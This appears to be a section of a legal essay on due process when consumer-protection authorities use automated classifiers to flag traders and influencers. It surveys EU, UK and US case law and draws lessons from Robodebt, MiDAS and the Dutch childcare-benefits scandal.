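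A case can fail if the data it rests on was collected illegally. In *WebMindLicenses* (2015), Hungarian tax officials had used intercepted communications and emails from a parallel criminal investigation. The Court of Justice ruled that the national court had to disregard any evidence obtained in breach of the Charter, and annul the tax decision if nothing else supported it. If a flag was used only to select a trader for investigation, the authority can often gather new evidence lawfully. National law largely determines whether the authority can use that new evidence despite the illegal first step.

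### Notice of the allegation

A trader has to know the alleged facts in enough detail to answer them. "The lamp was still 20% off at 00:10 on 4 November, Warsaw time" is detailed enough, unlike a classifier's score. If officers have verified the facts themselves, the authority has no general duty to say that software found the page. But if it alleges 412 restarts based on a program's count, the notice should identify the 412 pages and the method, because the trader cannot dispute the number without them.

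The time between a flag and a notice also matters. Italian law used to give AGCM 90 days to notify a company once it knew the essential elements of a suspected breach, which could happen with the first complaint. If AGCM missed the deadline, it lost the case. In *Trenitalia* (2025), a dispute over a railway company's ticket-search system, the Court of Justice ruled that the deadline, combined with losing the case for missing it, made consumer law too hard to enforce. The ruling helps authorities that use automated monitoring, because they could not meet a strict deadline running from every flag when the software produces 1,768 of them.

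Authorities still have to act within a reasonable time, and delay is particularly unfair after an automated check. The authority keeps its captures, but the shop may delete its old promotion schedules and lose the employee who set the timers. If the authority waits three years after a flag to contact the shop, it may have the only surviving record of the offer.

### Access to the file

Hungarian tax officials denied Glencore a tax deduction, relying partly on findings from investigations into its suppliers. In *Glencore Agriculture Hungary* (2019), the Court of Justice ruled that a taxpayer must be able to see, on request, the evidence behind the decision and anything else in the file that could help its defence. The authority can withhold material only when the public interest justifies it, for example to protect other people's business secrets.

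Suppose the crawler visited the lamp page six times and found the timer on four visits. The shop should be able to see all six captures, even if the authority relies on only four. It should also be able to see any software output that helps its case. If the program recorded "discount reduced after deadline" and an officer later overruled it, that record supports the shop's argument that the original offer really ended. An authority therefore cannot withhold all of a screening tool's records just by calling the tool internal.

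The law is less settled on whether the trader can also see how the tool works. The most relevant ruling is *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), on an EU law that makes airlines hand over passenger data. Police units compare the data with criteria meant to identify people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human rights organisation challenged the system. The Court of Justice upheld it but interpreted the law narrowly, partly because officials who reviewed the automated matches had rejected at least five out of six.

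The Court required a person to review each match, following clear and objective criteria. It also ruled out machine learning that can change its own criteria or their weights without human intervention, because the law requires the criteria to be "pre-determined". It added that if nobody can understand why a program produced a match, the passenger may lose the right to an effective remedy. Officials need not reveal the criteria during the administrative stage, but passengers must be able to understand enough about how the criteria work to decide whether to sue. If they sue, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the program works, and so must the passenger unless state security is at stake.

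The ban on self-changing criteria does not easily extend to consumer enforcement. It depends on the wording of one law, and scanning shop pages intrudes far less on private life than profiling nearly everyone who flies. Most classifiers also stay fixed until someone retrains them. The ruling on access in court extends more easily because it rests on Article 47 of the Charter, which also protects companies. Still, a court would probably see little need to examine the weights of a classifier that only led officers to a restarted timer, since the shop can contest the timer itself.

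Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, went further in a 2019 ruling on software that had assigned teachers to schools. It held that people affected must be able to learn how such software decides, and that judges must be able to review it fully. In a later judgment the same year, it held that trade secrecy does not justify withholding this information, because companies that supply software for the exercise of public power accept the transparency this requires. Appeals against AGCM's decisions can reach the same court. But the teachers' software made the decisions itself, so the rulings are more relevant to a program that calculates fines than to one that suggests which shops to visit.

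### The hearing

An authority has to hear a trader before taking a measure that harms the trader, but usually not before opening an investigation. If software wrongly selects a trader, the trader may therefore have no chance to object until it has handed over its records.

The hearing is useful only if the trader can challenge the evidence. Officials relied on Deghi's own spreadsheet, so Deghi could check it and argue that they had misread it. A shop facing a software count similarly needs the captured pages and the program's decision on each. It might then show that 60 of the 412 timers belonged to offers it had properly extended. The officials must also have time to check those 60 and the authority to drop them.

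A procedural mistake does not always lead a court to annul a penalty. In *Kamino* (2014), a customs case, the Court of Justice said that a failure to hear someone leads to annulment only if the outcome might otherwise have been different. Failure to disclose a screening score will therefore probably make no difference if the shop's own schedule proves that the timer was false, but the shop has a much better argument if a disputed software count increased the fine.

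### The burden of proof

The authority has to prove the breach, and a classifier's good test score is not enough to prove it. In a puzzle by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen (1977), 1,000 people attend a rodeo but only 499 have paid. A randomly chosen spectator is more likely than not to have sneaked in, yet most people think it would be wrong to hold that spectator liable on the numbers alone. Likewise, an authority could not fine a shop just because 95% of shops in its sector use false timers.

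A flag is better evidence than a sector average because it is based on something on the trader's own page. But a precision of 95% describes flags in general, and this trader's page may be an unusual one that the software misclassifies. If the program recorded that the lamp was still on sale on the same terms after midnight, the authority can offer that observation and the saved page as proof, whereas if it produced only a score, the authority has little evidence beyond the 95% figure.

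Software counts can still support a penalty if the authority tests them. Suppose officers check a random sample of 50 of the 412 timers and find that all 50 are false. By the rule of three, the program's error rate among the 412 could still be as high as about 6%, or 25 timers, so the authority could safely allege at least 387 false timers. The officers' 50 findings prove that the shop used the practice, so the larger count would matter mainly for the size of the fine.

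Article 12 of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lets courts and authorities require a trader to provide evidence for a factual claim, if this is appropriate in the circumstances and takes account of the trader's legitimate interests. If the trader can't, the court or authority may treat the claim as inaccurate. An authority that suspects a false "Only 2 left" message can therefore ask the shop for its stock figures. But it should have a reason to ask that shop, because automatically sending such demands to every shop with a stock message would make thousands of honest traders prove their claims.

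Article 12 is less useful against an influencer, because someone who hides a payment has usually made no factual claim to support. The influencer may also have a right to silence. In *DB v Consob* (2021), a case about insider dealing, the Court of Justice ruled that authorities may not punish an individual for withholding answers that could expose that person to a penalty of a criminal nature. Companies have a narrower right and must generally answer factual questions. An authority investigating a suspected paid post may therefore do better to ask the brand.

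### Reasons and appeal

The final decision has to give reasons that the trader can challenge and a court can review. In its decision against Deghi, AGCM met this requirement by answering the company's arguments about the thirty days and the spreadsheet. A statement that a reliable model had classified the promotion as misleading would not have been enough. If the software only selected the trader for investigation, the decision usually does not have to mention it.

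A court must also be able to decide the case for itself. In *Menarini Diagnostics v. Italy* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights examined a €6 million AGCM fine for price-fixing. The AGCM had both investigated and punished the company, but the human rights court accepted this because administrative judges could review the facts, the law and the fine. One judge dissented, arguing that the Italian courts could not really replace the authority's technical assessments with their own.

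The dissent matters more when the technical assessment comes from a classifier. A judge can compare two captures to check whether a timer restarted, but cannot tell from a score alone whether it is right. If judges accept the authority's assurance that its model works, the appeal no longer remedies the problem that the authority both investigated and decided the case. They could instead appoint an expert to rerun the tool, if the authority has kept the version it used.

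### Extra rights for influencers and sole traders

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects individuals, including those acting in a business capacity, but generally not companies. Article 22 limits decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Two rulings on credit scores clarify how far these protections extend.

In *SCHUFA* (2023), a bank refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise, there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the bank would not know how the score arose and the agency could say that it had decided nothing.

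An influencer could use the same argument against an authority whose officers confirm nearly every flag. A high confirmation rate is weak evidence by itself, because the software may be accurate. Blind checks would be better evidence, for instance if they showed that officers confirmed flags on half of the lawful posts.

A fine is clearly significant enough for Article 22 to apply, and publicly naming an influencer probably is too. A reminder of the disclosure rules probably is not, and a demand for contracts is a borderline case. Even where Article 22 applies, national law may authorise the automated decision if that law includes suitable safeguards. *SCHUFA* is therefore a serious obstacle to automatic fines, but it rarely prevents an authority from using flags to decide which posts officers read.

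In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to show how far different personal data would have changed the result.

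For the post about blue eye make-up, such an explanation might be that the software would not have flagged it without the brand tags. A fluent paragraph about the advertising code, written by a language model, would not be enough unless it also accurately reflected why the software flagged the post.

The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret. The company has to show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests. A consumer authority could submit a supplier's model for the same kind of review. But the influencer's right to this explanation is clearest when the decision is automated under Article 22. National law can also restrict access to protect an investigation. A limited company with the same complaint has to rely on the general rights to see its file and to be given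 reasons.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the sensitive uses, such as assessing people's creditworthiness or their eligibility for public benefits, but does not include checking traders for unfair sales practices. The 2026 amendments postponed the main duties for the listed uses to December 2027 and did not add consumer enforcement to the list.

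There may be an exception where a breach of consumer law is also a crime. In France, misleading commercial practices are a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, and officials of the consumer authority, the DGCCRF, investigate them. The AI Act defines law enforcement authorities to include public bodies with the power to investigate crimes, and the high-risk list in Annex III includes some tools that such bodies use to profile individuals or assess the reliability of evidence. A French tool that profiled influencers could therefore be high-risk. A program that checks a company's countdown timer does not profile anyone and would probably fall outside the list.

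Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision, but only if the system is on the Act's list of high-risk systems. Most traders therefore cannot use it against a consumer authority. Their rights to a hearing and to reasons for the decision don't depend on the AI Act, so an authority gains little by arguing that its tool is not high-risk.

### The Commission as an enforcer

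The European Commission currently coordinates national authorities in cross-border cases but cannot fine a trader for breaking these consumer rules. On 11 November 2026 it proposed a new cooperation regulation, COM(2026) 1120, to replace the current one. Under the proposal, the Commission could investigate very large cases itself and fine a trader up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the Commission's *Consumer protection cooperation regulation*. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains that the proposal depends on turning the directive on unfair practices into a regulation, because the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly.

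The change could greatly increase fines. A trader might have a worldwide turnover of €500 million, with €100 million of it from the countries affected. In a coordinated case, national law must set the maximum fine at no less than 4% of the €100 million, or €4 million. Under the change, the Commission could fine the same trader up to €30 million. Fines of that size would almost certainly count as criminal in nature.

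The Commission's power would cover "widespread infringements with a Union dimension". Goanta and Spanakis explain that the present regulation defines these as infringements that harm, or are likely to harm, consumers in at least two-thirds of member states (18 of 27) that together have at least two-thirds of the EU's population. A crawler in Warsaw cannot show what a shop displays to customers in Portugal, so the evidence would have to include captures from many countries or records showing that the shop used one design everywhere.

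An authority needs less evidence to start such a case today. After a sweep, it needs only a reasonable suspicion to alert the rest of the network, according to Hogan Lovells' *European Commission investigations under the CPC Regulation*. Tested flags from several countries could probably support that suspicion, but they would not be enough on their own to support a fine.

The Commission's summary of the proposal mentions neither the rights of defence nor digital tools. Article 41 of the Charter would still bind the Commission, and a trader could go to the EU's General Court. In competition cases, EU law lets the judges change the amount of a fine as well as annul it. Traders would have a stronger remedy against a mistaken software count if the final regulation gave judges the same power.

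The proposal would also set timelines for key steps and improve the coordination of penalties when several countries collect fines, according to EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026). Coordination protects traders as well as authorities, because one mistake in a detector used by five countries can produce five investigations. BEUC asked for clearer rules on the ban on double punishment in *Strengthening the coordinated enforcement of consumer protection rules* (2022). In the Volkswagen case, the Court of Justice allowed two punishments for the same facts only under strict conditions, including coordination between the authorities and a proportionate total penalty.

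Three European retail associations accept a stronger role for the Commission in these large cases if its powers are clearly defined and proportionate. One of them, EuroCommerce (2026), had also asked for enforcement to make more use of new technologies and data sharing. The Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate the proposal.

### The United Kingdom

The CMA can fine traders itself, so their protection depends heavily on its procedure and on the appeal, where they can argue that it got the facts wrong. A flag may help justify opening a case, but the CMA needs proof on the balance of probabilities to issue a final notice.

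English courts have traditionally presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise. This presumption made it harder for sub-postmasters to defend themselves in the Post Office scandal. It makes some sense for a clock that timestamps a capture, but much less for a language model that decides whether two lamps are the same product. To rebut the presumption, a trader needs evidence such as the tool's error rates and logs, which the CMA holds.

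Public bodies must also check for discrimination before they rely on software. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over live facial recognition, partly because the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept details of its training data confidential, but the court did not accept this as an excuse. The same equality duty applies to the CMA. It would matter more for a tool that selects individuals, such as influencers, than for one that checks companies' prices.

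*SCHUFA* does not bind British courts, because the Court of Justice decided it after Brexit. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision about an individual is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved. When such a decision is significant, the individual has a right to receive information about it, comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. An officer who clicks "confirm" on every flag would probably not be meaningfully involved.

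### The United States

A weak flag is enough for an American agency to start an investigation. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), an FTC case, the Supreme Court said that an agency may investigate on mere suspicion, or just to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law. The trader usually can't go to court to challenge the FTC's decision to issue a complaint. In *FTC v. Standard Oil* (1980), the Court ruled that the FTC's statement that it had "reason to believe" the company was breaking the law was not a final action, so the company had to wait until the case ended.

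Constitutional due process applies only when the government takes away someone's life, liberty or property, which a warning letter generally does not do. Bad publicity may not be enough either. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police had put a man's photograph on a flyer of "active shoplifters", and the Supreme Court held that damage to reputation alone did not trigger due process protection.

When a penalty does trigger it, courts decide how much procedure is necessary with the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about ending disability benefits without a prior hearing. They consider three things:

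- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a wrongful decision under the existing procedure, and how much an additional safeguard would probably reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

If an agency penalised every influencer the software flagged in the earlier example of 10,000 posts, 1,303 of the 1,768 penalties would be wrong. If officers spent ten minutes reviewing each flag and wrongly confirmed 5% of the mistaken ones, they would prevent 1,238 wrongful penalties but also dismiss 23 correct flags. The review would take about 295 hours, or 14 minutes for each wrongful penalty avoided. The agency would probably struggle to justify skipping it under *Mathews*.

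The test protects small groups less. The Supreme Court said that the procedures required depend on the risk of error in the general run of cases, not in rare exceptions. A tool that rarely errs overall could therefore pass even if it often misreads the pages that small businesses build themselves. Those businesses' lawyers would have to persuade a court to assess the tool separately for that group.

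Federal courts that impose civil penalties have strict rules on expert evidence. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the judge considers a method's known error rate and whether the method is testable, other experts have reviewed it, standards control its use, and specialists generally accept it. A 2023 amendment to Rule 702 made explicit that the side offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements.

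If the FTC relied on an agent like the one Sun and colleagues tested, a defence lawyer would point out that the agent's instructions contained examples from the test sites. The lawyer would ask for results from new sites and for the error rate on the pattern in dispute. The FTC could avoid much of this challenge by presenting a recording of the procedure, with an officer to testify about it.

In August 2025, a committee on the federal rules of evidence published a draft Rule 707 for comment. It would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. This would stop a party from avoiding scrutiny of a classifier by presenting its output without anyone to explain it. In FTC hearings, the judge can admit evidence more freely, but the evidence must still be reliable.

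### Technological due process

Danielle Citron, an American law professor, proposed a broader set of safeguards in *Technological Due Process* (2008). She argued that automated systems undermine the distinction between making rules and applying them, on which administrative law depends. An agency normally makes general rules with public participation and then applies them to individuals at hearings. When programmers translate a rule into code, they may change it without any public process, and the program then applies the changed rule to thousands of people who never get a proper hearing.

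Citron proposed that systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision so that the agency can give meaningful notice. Hearing officers would learn about automation bias and would have to explain in detail why they relied on a computer's output. Agencies would test their software, make its source code public, and not automate policies that require discretion. Citron also argued that courts applying *Mathews* should count the benefit to everyone if one hearing exposes a fault in the program.

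This last argument fits consumer enforcement well. If a hearing shows that a detector confuses children's coats with adult ones, correcting it protects every clothing shop, so the hearing is worth more than the fine in dispute. The proposal on discretion fits less well because, although judging whether a design misleads the average consumer requires discretion, officers can still usefully use software to select pages for them to judge.

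*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) argues that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. The code of a learned classifier reveals little about why it flags one page and not another. The paper suggests cryptographic methods instead. In a simple version, an authority would publish a hash of its selection rule before a sweep. A court could later check the rule against the hash to confirm that officials had not changed it to catch a particular trader. This check would not show that the rule was sensible or fair.

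Other scholars doubt that people need a human decision. *Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017) argues that agencies can use machine learning within existing American law, since *Mathews* favours whichever procedure reduces errors at a reasonable cost. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) points out that human decisions can also be biased and hard to explain, and suggests that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might serve people better.

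These objections are strongest where a machine has all the relevant facts and someone can measure its accuracy. A program that subtracts one price from another may well be fairer than a tired officer. But the trader's records show whether a post was paid for or whether stock was really low, and better calibration cannot supply that information. A hearing is a courtesy to the trader, but it can sometimes also provide the missing evidence, such as a contract or a stock list.

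Goanta and Spanakis also warn that public enforcement may pass indirectly into private hands. Authorities that lack technical staff tend to buy software, and they may be unable to tell whether it works. Money spent on suppliers can't be used to build the authority's own expertise. The supplier's choices also add private discretion to decisions that the authority's legal powers already leave fairly open. Goanta and Spanakis recommend that authorities bring together lawyers, technologists and behavioural scientists, and develop tools with universities and civil society.

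Their article is a position paper and documents no case in which a consumer authority punished a trader because of bad commercial software. ACM and UOKiK have since moved in the direction the article recommends by building their own tools. But an authority that builds its tool on a company's language model still depends on that company and cannot inspect the model's training data.

Outsourcing does not reduce what the authority has to prove. If a supplier refuses to let a court examine a classifier whose output is the main evidence, the authority may have to drop that evidence. The purchase contract should therefore give the authority the right to keep the version it used, rerun it for an appeal and show the results to the trader.

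## When the flag was wrong: challenge, correction and liability

Some wrong flags will get past the officers and become cases. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, a crawler confuses a shop's adult coat with the cheaper children's version and flags a genuine discount. The officer who checks the flag looks at the same saved pages and makes the same mistake.

### From an inquiry to a fine

The authority asks the shop for its price records, and an employee spends two days exporting them. The shop can contest the suspicion most quickly by replying with the product codes of both coats, which show that the captures mix them up. If the request is binding, the shop may also be able to challenge it in court. In *État luxembourgeois v B* (2020), a tax case, the Court of Justice held that someone ordered to hand over information must be able to challenge the order without first disobeying it. If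 the authority accepts the explanation, it drops the case, but it is unlikely to compensate the shop for the two days of work.

A bare denial may not be enough. In one case decided by the Vlaamse Regulator voor de Media, the Flemish media regulator, an influencer replied to one of its messages that her post was not advertising. The investigators explained the rules to her again and then examined nearly four weeks of her videos. A short statement from the brand that it had not paid her or sent her anything would have given them something to check.

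A public accusation is harder to undo, because fewer people read a correction than the original story. A trader who learns of a planned publication in time can ask a judge to stop it. ACM, for example, generally has to wait ten working days before publishing a sanction decision, which leaves time for such a request. After publication, the trader has to show not only that the suspicion was mistaken but also, for instance, that officials leaked it or presented it as established guilt. In *Franchet and Byk* (2008), the EU's General Court awarded two officials €56,000 partly because leaks from an anti-fraud investigation had made them look guilty.

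The authority might also order the shop to remove the offer. Under the EU regulation on cooperation between consumer authorities, it can have online content removed or access restricted if nothing else would stop serious harm to consumers. A shop that receives such an order on 25 November needs a judge to suspend it within days, because a ruling in January would come too late to save the Black Friday sales. Judges usually require a plausible case and harm that money cannot repair later. Lost sales often don't count as such harm unless they threaten the survival of the business.

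If the authority fines the shop, the shop can appeal and use its price records to show that no breach took place. If a court annuls the decision, the authority has to repay the fine. In *Printeos* (2021), the Court of Justice held that the European Commission also owes interest on annulled fines, which would matter if the Commission gains the power to fine traders. A public defeat over a mismatched coat also damages the authority's credibility, and other shops will question its product matching, including some whose discounts really were false.

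### Why no classifier error has overturned a penalty

No court is known to have overturned a consumer-law penalty because a classifier made a mistake. This is weak evidence that classifiers are accurate, because authorities mostly use them to choose which traders to investigate. By the time a case reaches a judge, officers are usually relying on saved web pages and company records instead of the flag. If that evidence shows that the flag was wrong, the authority drops the case and seldom publishes the reason. Many traders would rather change a web page than pay a lawyer, and they may not know that software selected them.

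The nearest European example is a merger case involving a statistical model, not a detector. In 2013 the Commission prohibited the parcel company UPS from buying its rival TNT, relying partly on a model that predicted the effect on prices. It had discussed earlier versions of the model with UPS but did not show UPS the final one. The General Court annulled the decision in 2017, and the Court of Justice upheld that judgment in 2019. UPS had to show only that it might have defended itself better if it had seen the final version, not that the model was wrong. A trader disputing a count made by software could make a similar argument, which would probably be easier than proving that a classifier had failed.

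### Disputed influencer posts in the Netherlands

Gui and colleagues warn that regulators can misjudge a post even after close scrutiny and so penalise an influencer unfairly. They cite a 2023 case before Stichting Reclame Code, the Dutch advertising industry's self-regulator, where Tjomme Dooper, a co-author of the study, works. The case led to complaints, and an independent jury gave legal reasons for its decision. The study does not describe the post or the outcome, or attribute the mistake to software, so the case is evidence of human rather than classifier error.

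Software could have played a part, because the self-regulator, Stichting Reclame Code, was already using some. Its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2023* (2024), describes an Influencer Monitor that checks large amounts of online content. Gui and colleagues name a platform called Influencer Monitor as an example of commercial software that uses keyword filters, which they say usually let some ordinary posts through. A separate, independent committee rules on complaints, normally at public hearings, and the parties can take its decision to an appeal board. Even if the monitor had found the post in the 2023 case, the jury would still have had to decide whether it was advertising.

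Two other cases before the same committee show what an accused brand may have to prove. In a 2018 case, the committee rejected a complaint about a family's video review of sweets. According to the ruling published by Stichting Reclame Code, the company behind two of the brands said that it had not known about the video and had supplied neither money nor sweets. The bed company Swiss Sense was less successful. It said that it had given a vlogger a discount only after she made her first video about its bed, but according to Mondaq's *Clandestine advertising on social media*, it was unclear whether that video was already online when she got the discount. The committee held this against Swiss Sense, finding that the company should have shown more convincingly that it had not sponsored the video.

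The difference is probably that the discount gave the committee a specific reason for suspicion, which a flag based only on a brand tag does not. Lack of payment is also not always a complete defence under the industry's rules, because the benefit that creates a duty to disclose can be publicity or extra followers (*Reclamecode Social Media & Influencer Marketing (RSM) 2022*, as published by DDMA, 2022).

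The committee can recommend that an advertiser stop but cannot impose a fine. The Dutch Media Authority can fine up to €225,000, according to Hoogenraad & Haak's *DMA issues first fine to TikTok vlogger for surreptitious advertising*. The authority spoke to the vlogger and warned her before issuing that first fine, so someone wrongly accused would have had two chances to explain.

### Why an annulled decision rarely brings damages

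A trader who wins an appeal gets the fine back, but is not automatically compensated for lost sales or damage to its reputation. Under *Brasserie du Pêcheur* (1996), anyone claiming compensation from a member state for a breach of EU law must show that the rule was meant to give individuals rights, that the breach was sufficiently serious, and that it directly caused the loss. Courts judge seriousness partly by how clear the rule was, how much discretion it left and whether the mistake was excusable. Similar conditions apply to claims against the Commission.

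The main argument for this threshold is that authorities have to act on incomplete evidence, and might avoid difficult cases if they owed damages for every mistake. The General Court used this reasoning in *MyTravel* (2008) to refuse compensation, although it had earlier annulled the Commission's ban on a merger of two travel companies because the economic analysis was poor. In 2022 the court also rejected UPS's claim for about €1.7 billion. It accepted that withholding the model was a sufficiently serious breach, but found that UPS had not proved that this was why it lost the takeover.

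In Italy, where AGCM fined Deghi, a company seeking compensation generally has to show both that the authority's decision was unlawful and that the authority was at fault. Courts often infer fault from the unlawful decision, but the authority can answer that its error was excusable, for example because the facts were complicated. That defence might succeed if the authority confused two coats on poorly labelled pages, but it should fail if the authority had received the product codes and ignored them. Italian courts also refuse compensation for losses that the company could have avoided with ordinary diligence, including by appealing in time, so a shop that withheld the codes for six months would recover little. Dutch law is more generous because courts normally treat the authority as at fault once its decision is annulled, though the trader still has to prove its loss and that the decision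 caused it.

An influencer may have another route, because the GDPR entitles individuals to compensation for harm caused by a breach of its rules. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice held that the harm need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. A wrong flag does not necessarily breach those rules, but an authority that kept an influencer on a list of suspected offenders after learning of the mistake would struggle to defend the inaccurate record.

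The high threshold makes more sense for a single difficult decision than for a program that repeats one mistake. If an authority wrote to all 1,768 influencers in the earlier example, and the 1,303 who had not been advertising each spent €200 on advice, their combined loss would be about €260,000. None would sue over €200, so the authority would have little financial reason to fix the detector unless the influencers could claim as a group. Group claims were important in two of the three welfare scandals below.

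### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for welfare overpayments. It took a person's annual income from tax office records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported to the welfare agency. Suppose someone was unemployed and on benefits for half the year, then earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the other half. Their income for the year would be A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would treat the person as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, when they had earned nothing.

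The agency asked people to disprove the debt, often with payslips that were several years old. It treated those who could not find them, or never saw the letter, as owing the money. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, reports that the official inquiry found the results inaccurate and the method contrary to the Social Security Act. Having a person check each sum would not have helped, because the division was correct.

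Appeals did not stop the scheme either. Members of the administrative tribunal repeatedly ruled that averaging could not prove a debt, but the tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions. The department did not appeal the rulings or apply them to other people, so each one helped only the person who brought the case. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, yet the government kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019.

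The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reports that it wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The government itself counts more than 500,000 victims in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

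A class action was settled in 2020 in a deal worth A$1.2 billion, and the government cancelled every debt that relied on averaging. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* states that 54% of recipients got less than A$300 in compensation on top of refunds. The Independent reported that the government agreed to pay another A$475 million after the inquiry revealed that officials went ahead with the scheme despite knowing it was unlawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) investigated six people whom the inquiry had referred to it.

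### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. It flagged possible fraud when an employer's records did not match what a claimant had reported. A mismatch could come from an employer's error, and some arose because MiDAS spread a worker's quarterly pay over weeks in which the person had not worked. The system then sent the claimant a questionnaire. If no answer arrived within about ten days, it could automatically issue a finding of intentional fraud, even if the claimant had not read the questionnaire.

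Many of these messages went to online accounts that people had stopped using once their benefits ended. Some people learned of the decision only when the state took their wages or tax refunds, after the appeal deadline had passed. The penalty could be four times the overpayment, plus interest.

The agency later reviewed its fraud decisions from October 2013 to August 2015. The table gives its results, with the number of wrong decisions calculated from the percentages.

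| How the agency decided | Decisions | Share that were wrong | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |

Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure exactly how much they helped. But an error rate of 44% is far too high for accusations of fraud, and a rule that required only some human involvement would have allowed it.

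Michigan repaid about $21 million. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people could claim damages for a violation of their due process rights under the state constitution. This allowed them to seek payment for harm that a refund does not repair, such as a bankruptcy. The state then settled the class action for $20 million.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

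The Dutch tax administration wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters when they claimed help with childcare costs. In some investigations, officials suspected a childcare agency and extended the suspicion to all of its customers, assuming that about 80% of them were acting in bad faith. They also inferred from small gaps in the paperwork that a parent had no right to any benefit. A parent who had received €10,000 but could not prove a payment of €200 might have to repay the full €10,000.

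Software had a smaller part in the Dutch case than in Australia or Michigan. From 2013 a learned model gave applications a risk score, and staff examined those with the highest scores. Until 2018 one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. The data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Staff did not see why the model had given an application a high score. They checked for missing documents and, because the benefit was complicated, could often find that one was missing, so their review tended to confirm the suspicion.

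Parents had to prove every cost, often without seeing their full file. The courts failed them too, because until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted that the law required full repayment. The government resigned in January 2021, after a parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice. The state offered recognised victims at least €30,000 and cancelled many of their debts. By 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

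### What consumer authorities have in common with these agencies

Robodebt treated average income as a worker's actual pay for a fortnight, and a program that searches influencers' captions can similarly treat a missing label as proof of a hidden payment. In both cases the decisive fact is in someone else's records, so an influencer asked to prove that a brand paid nothing three years ago is in much the same position as a worker without old payslips. Officers who see only the data the classifier used also resemble the Dutch staff who examined high-scoring parents, although automation bias was not the Dutch staff's only problem.

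The differences mostly favour traders. The welfare agencies could stop a payment or take a tax refund, while a consumer authority usually has to prove a breach and give the trader a hearing before it can impose a fine. It also fines few traders, so officials can review each case properly. Larger companies have lawyers and price records, and they can survive a dispute that would leave a family unable to pay its rent. Influencers and small shops have less of this protection.

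A consumer authority's system would resemble Robodebt much more closely if it sent thousands of automatic letters demanding proof within two weeks and treated silence as an admission. Offering to settle for a small sum would make things worse, because an innocent influencer might pay €150 to avoid a €500 lawyer's bill. The authority could then mistake these payments for evidence that its flags were correct.

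### When the software missed a breach

A trader can rarely rely on not having been flagged. EU law protects someone's expectations only if an authority has given precise, unconditional and consistent assurances, and silence after a scan is not an assurance. Even an official decision may not protect a trader. In *Schenker* (2013), the Court of Justice held that companies could be fined for a cartel although they had relied on a law firm's advice and an earlier decision by the national competition authority. A trader would have a better argument if the authority had published a self-test and told traders that passing pages were lawful. The authority should therefore state what such a test does not check.

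Consumers have limited power to force an authority to act. In the United States, *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) established a presumption that courts will not review an agency's decision not to enforce. British law lets designated consumer bodies send the CMA a "super-complaint". The CMA must respond within 90 days but may decide to take no action. In the Netherlands, someone directly affected can ask ACM to enforce the law and challenge a refusal in court, though ACM may give other cases priority.

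Damages for inaction are rarer still. In *Peter Paul* (2004), German savers lost money when a poorly supervised bank collapsed. Under German law, the supervisor acted only in the public interest, and the Court of Justice ruled that EU banking law gave the savers no right to compensation from the supervisor. Consumers misled by a false countdown timer usually do better to claim against the shop, since the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive requires member states to give them remedies such as compensation or a price reduction.

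Courts therefore put little pressure on an authority to find its false negatives, and the under-enforcement Riefa warns about could last for years unless the authority audits the pages its classifier did not flag.

### Correcting an error

Suppose the coat shop's reply reaches the authority that ran the invented discount check, in which officers confirmed 72 flags at 14 shops. The authority should first pause every letter, deadline and payment that depends on product matching. It can let a case continue if officers have proved the breach independently, for example from a shop's own admission. Whoever orders the pause should not need consent from the team that built the tool.

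The authority should then tell the coat shop, within days and in plain words, that the accusation was wrong and what caused the error. It should also tell other shops whose cases are on hold, because they may be about to pay a fine or miss the deadline for an appeal. If the authority has sent the flag to authorities in other countries, they need the correction too.

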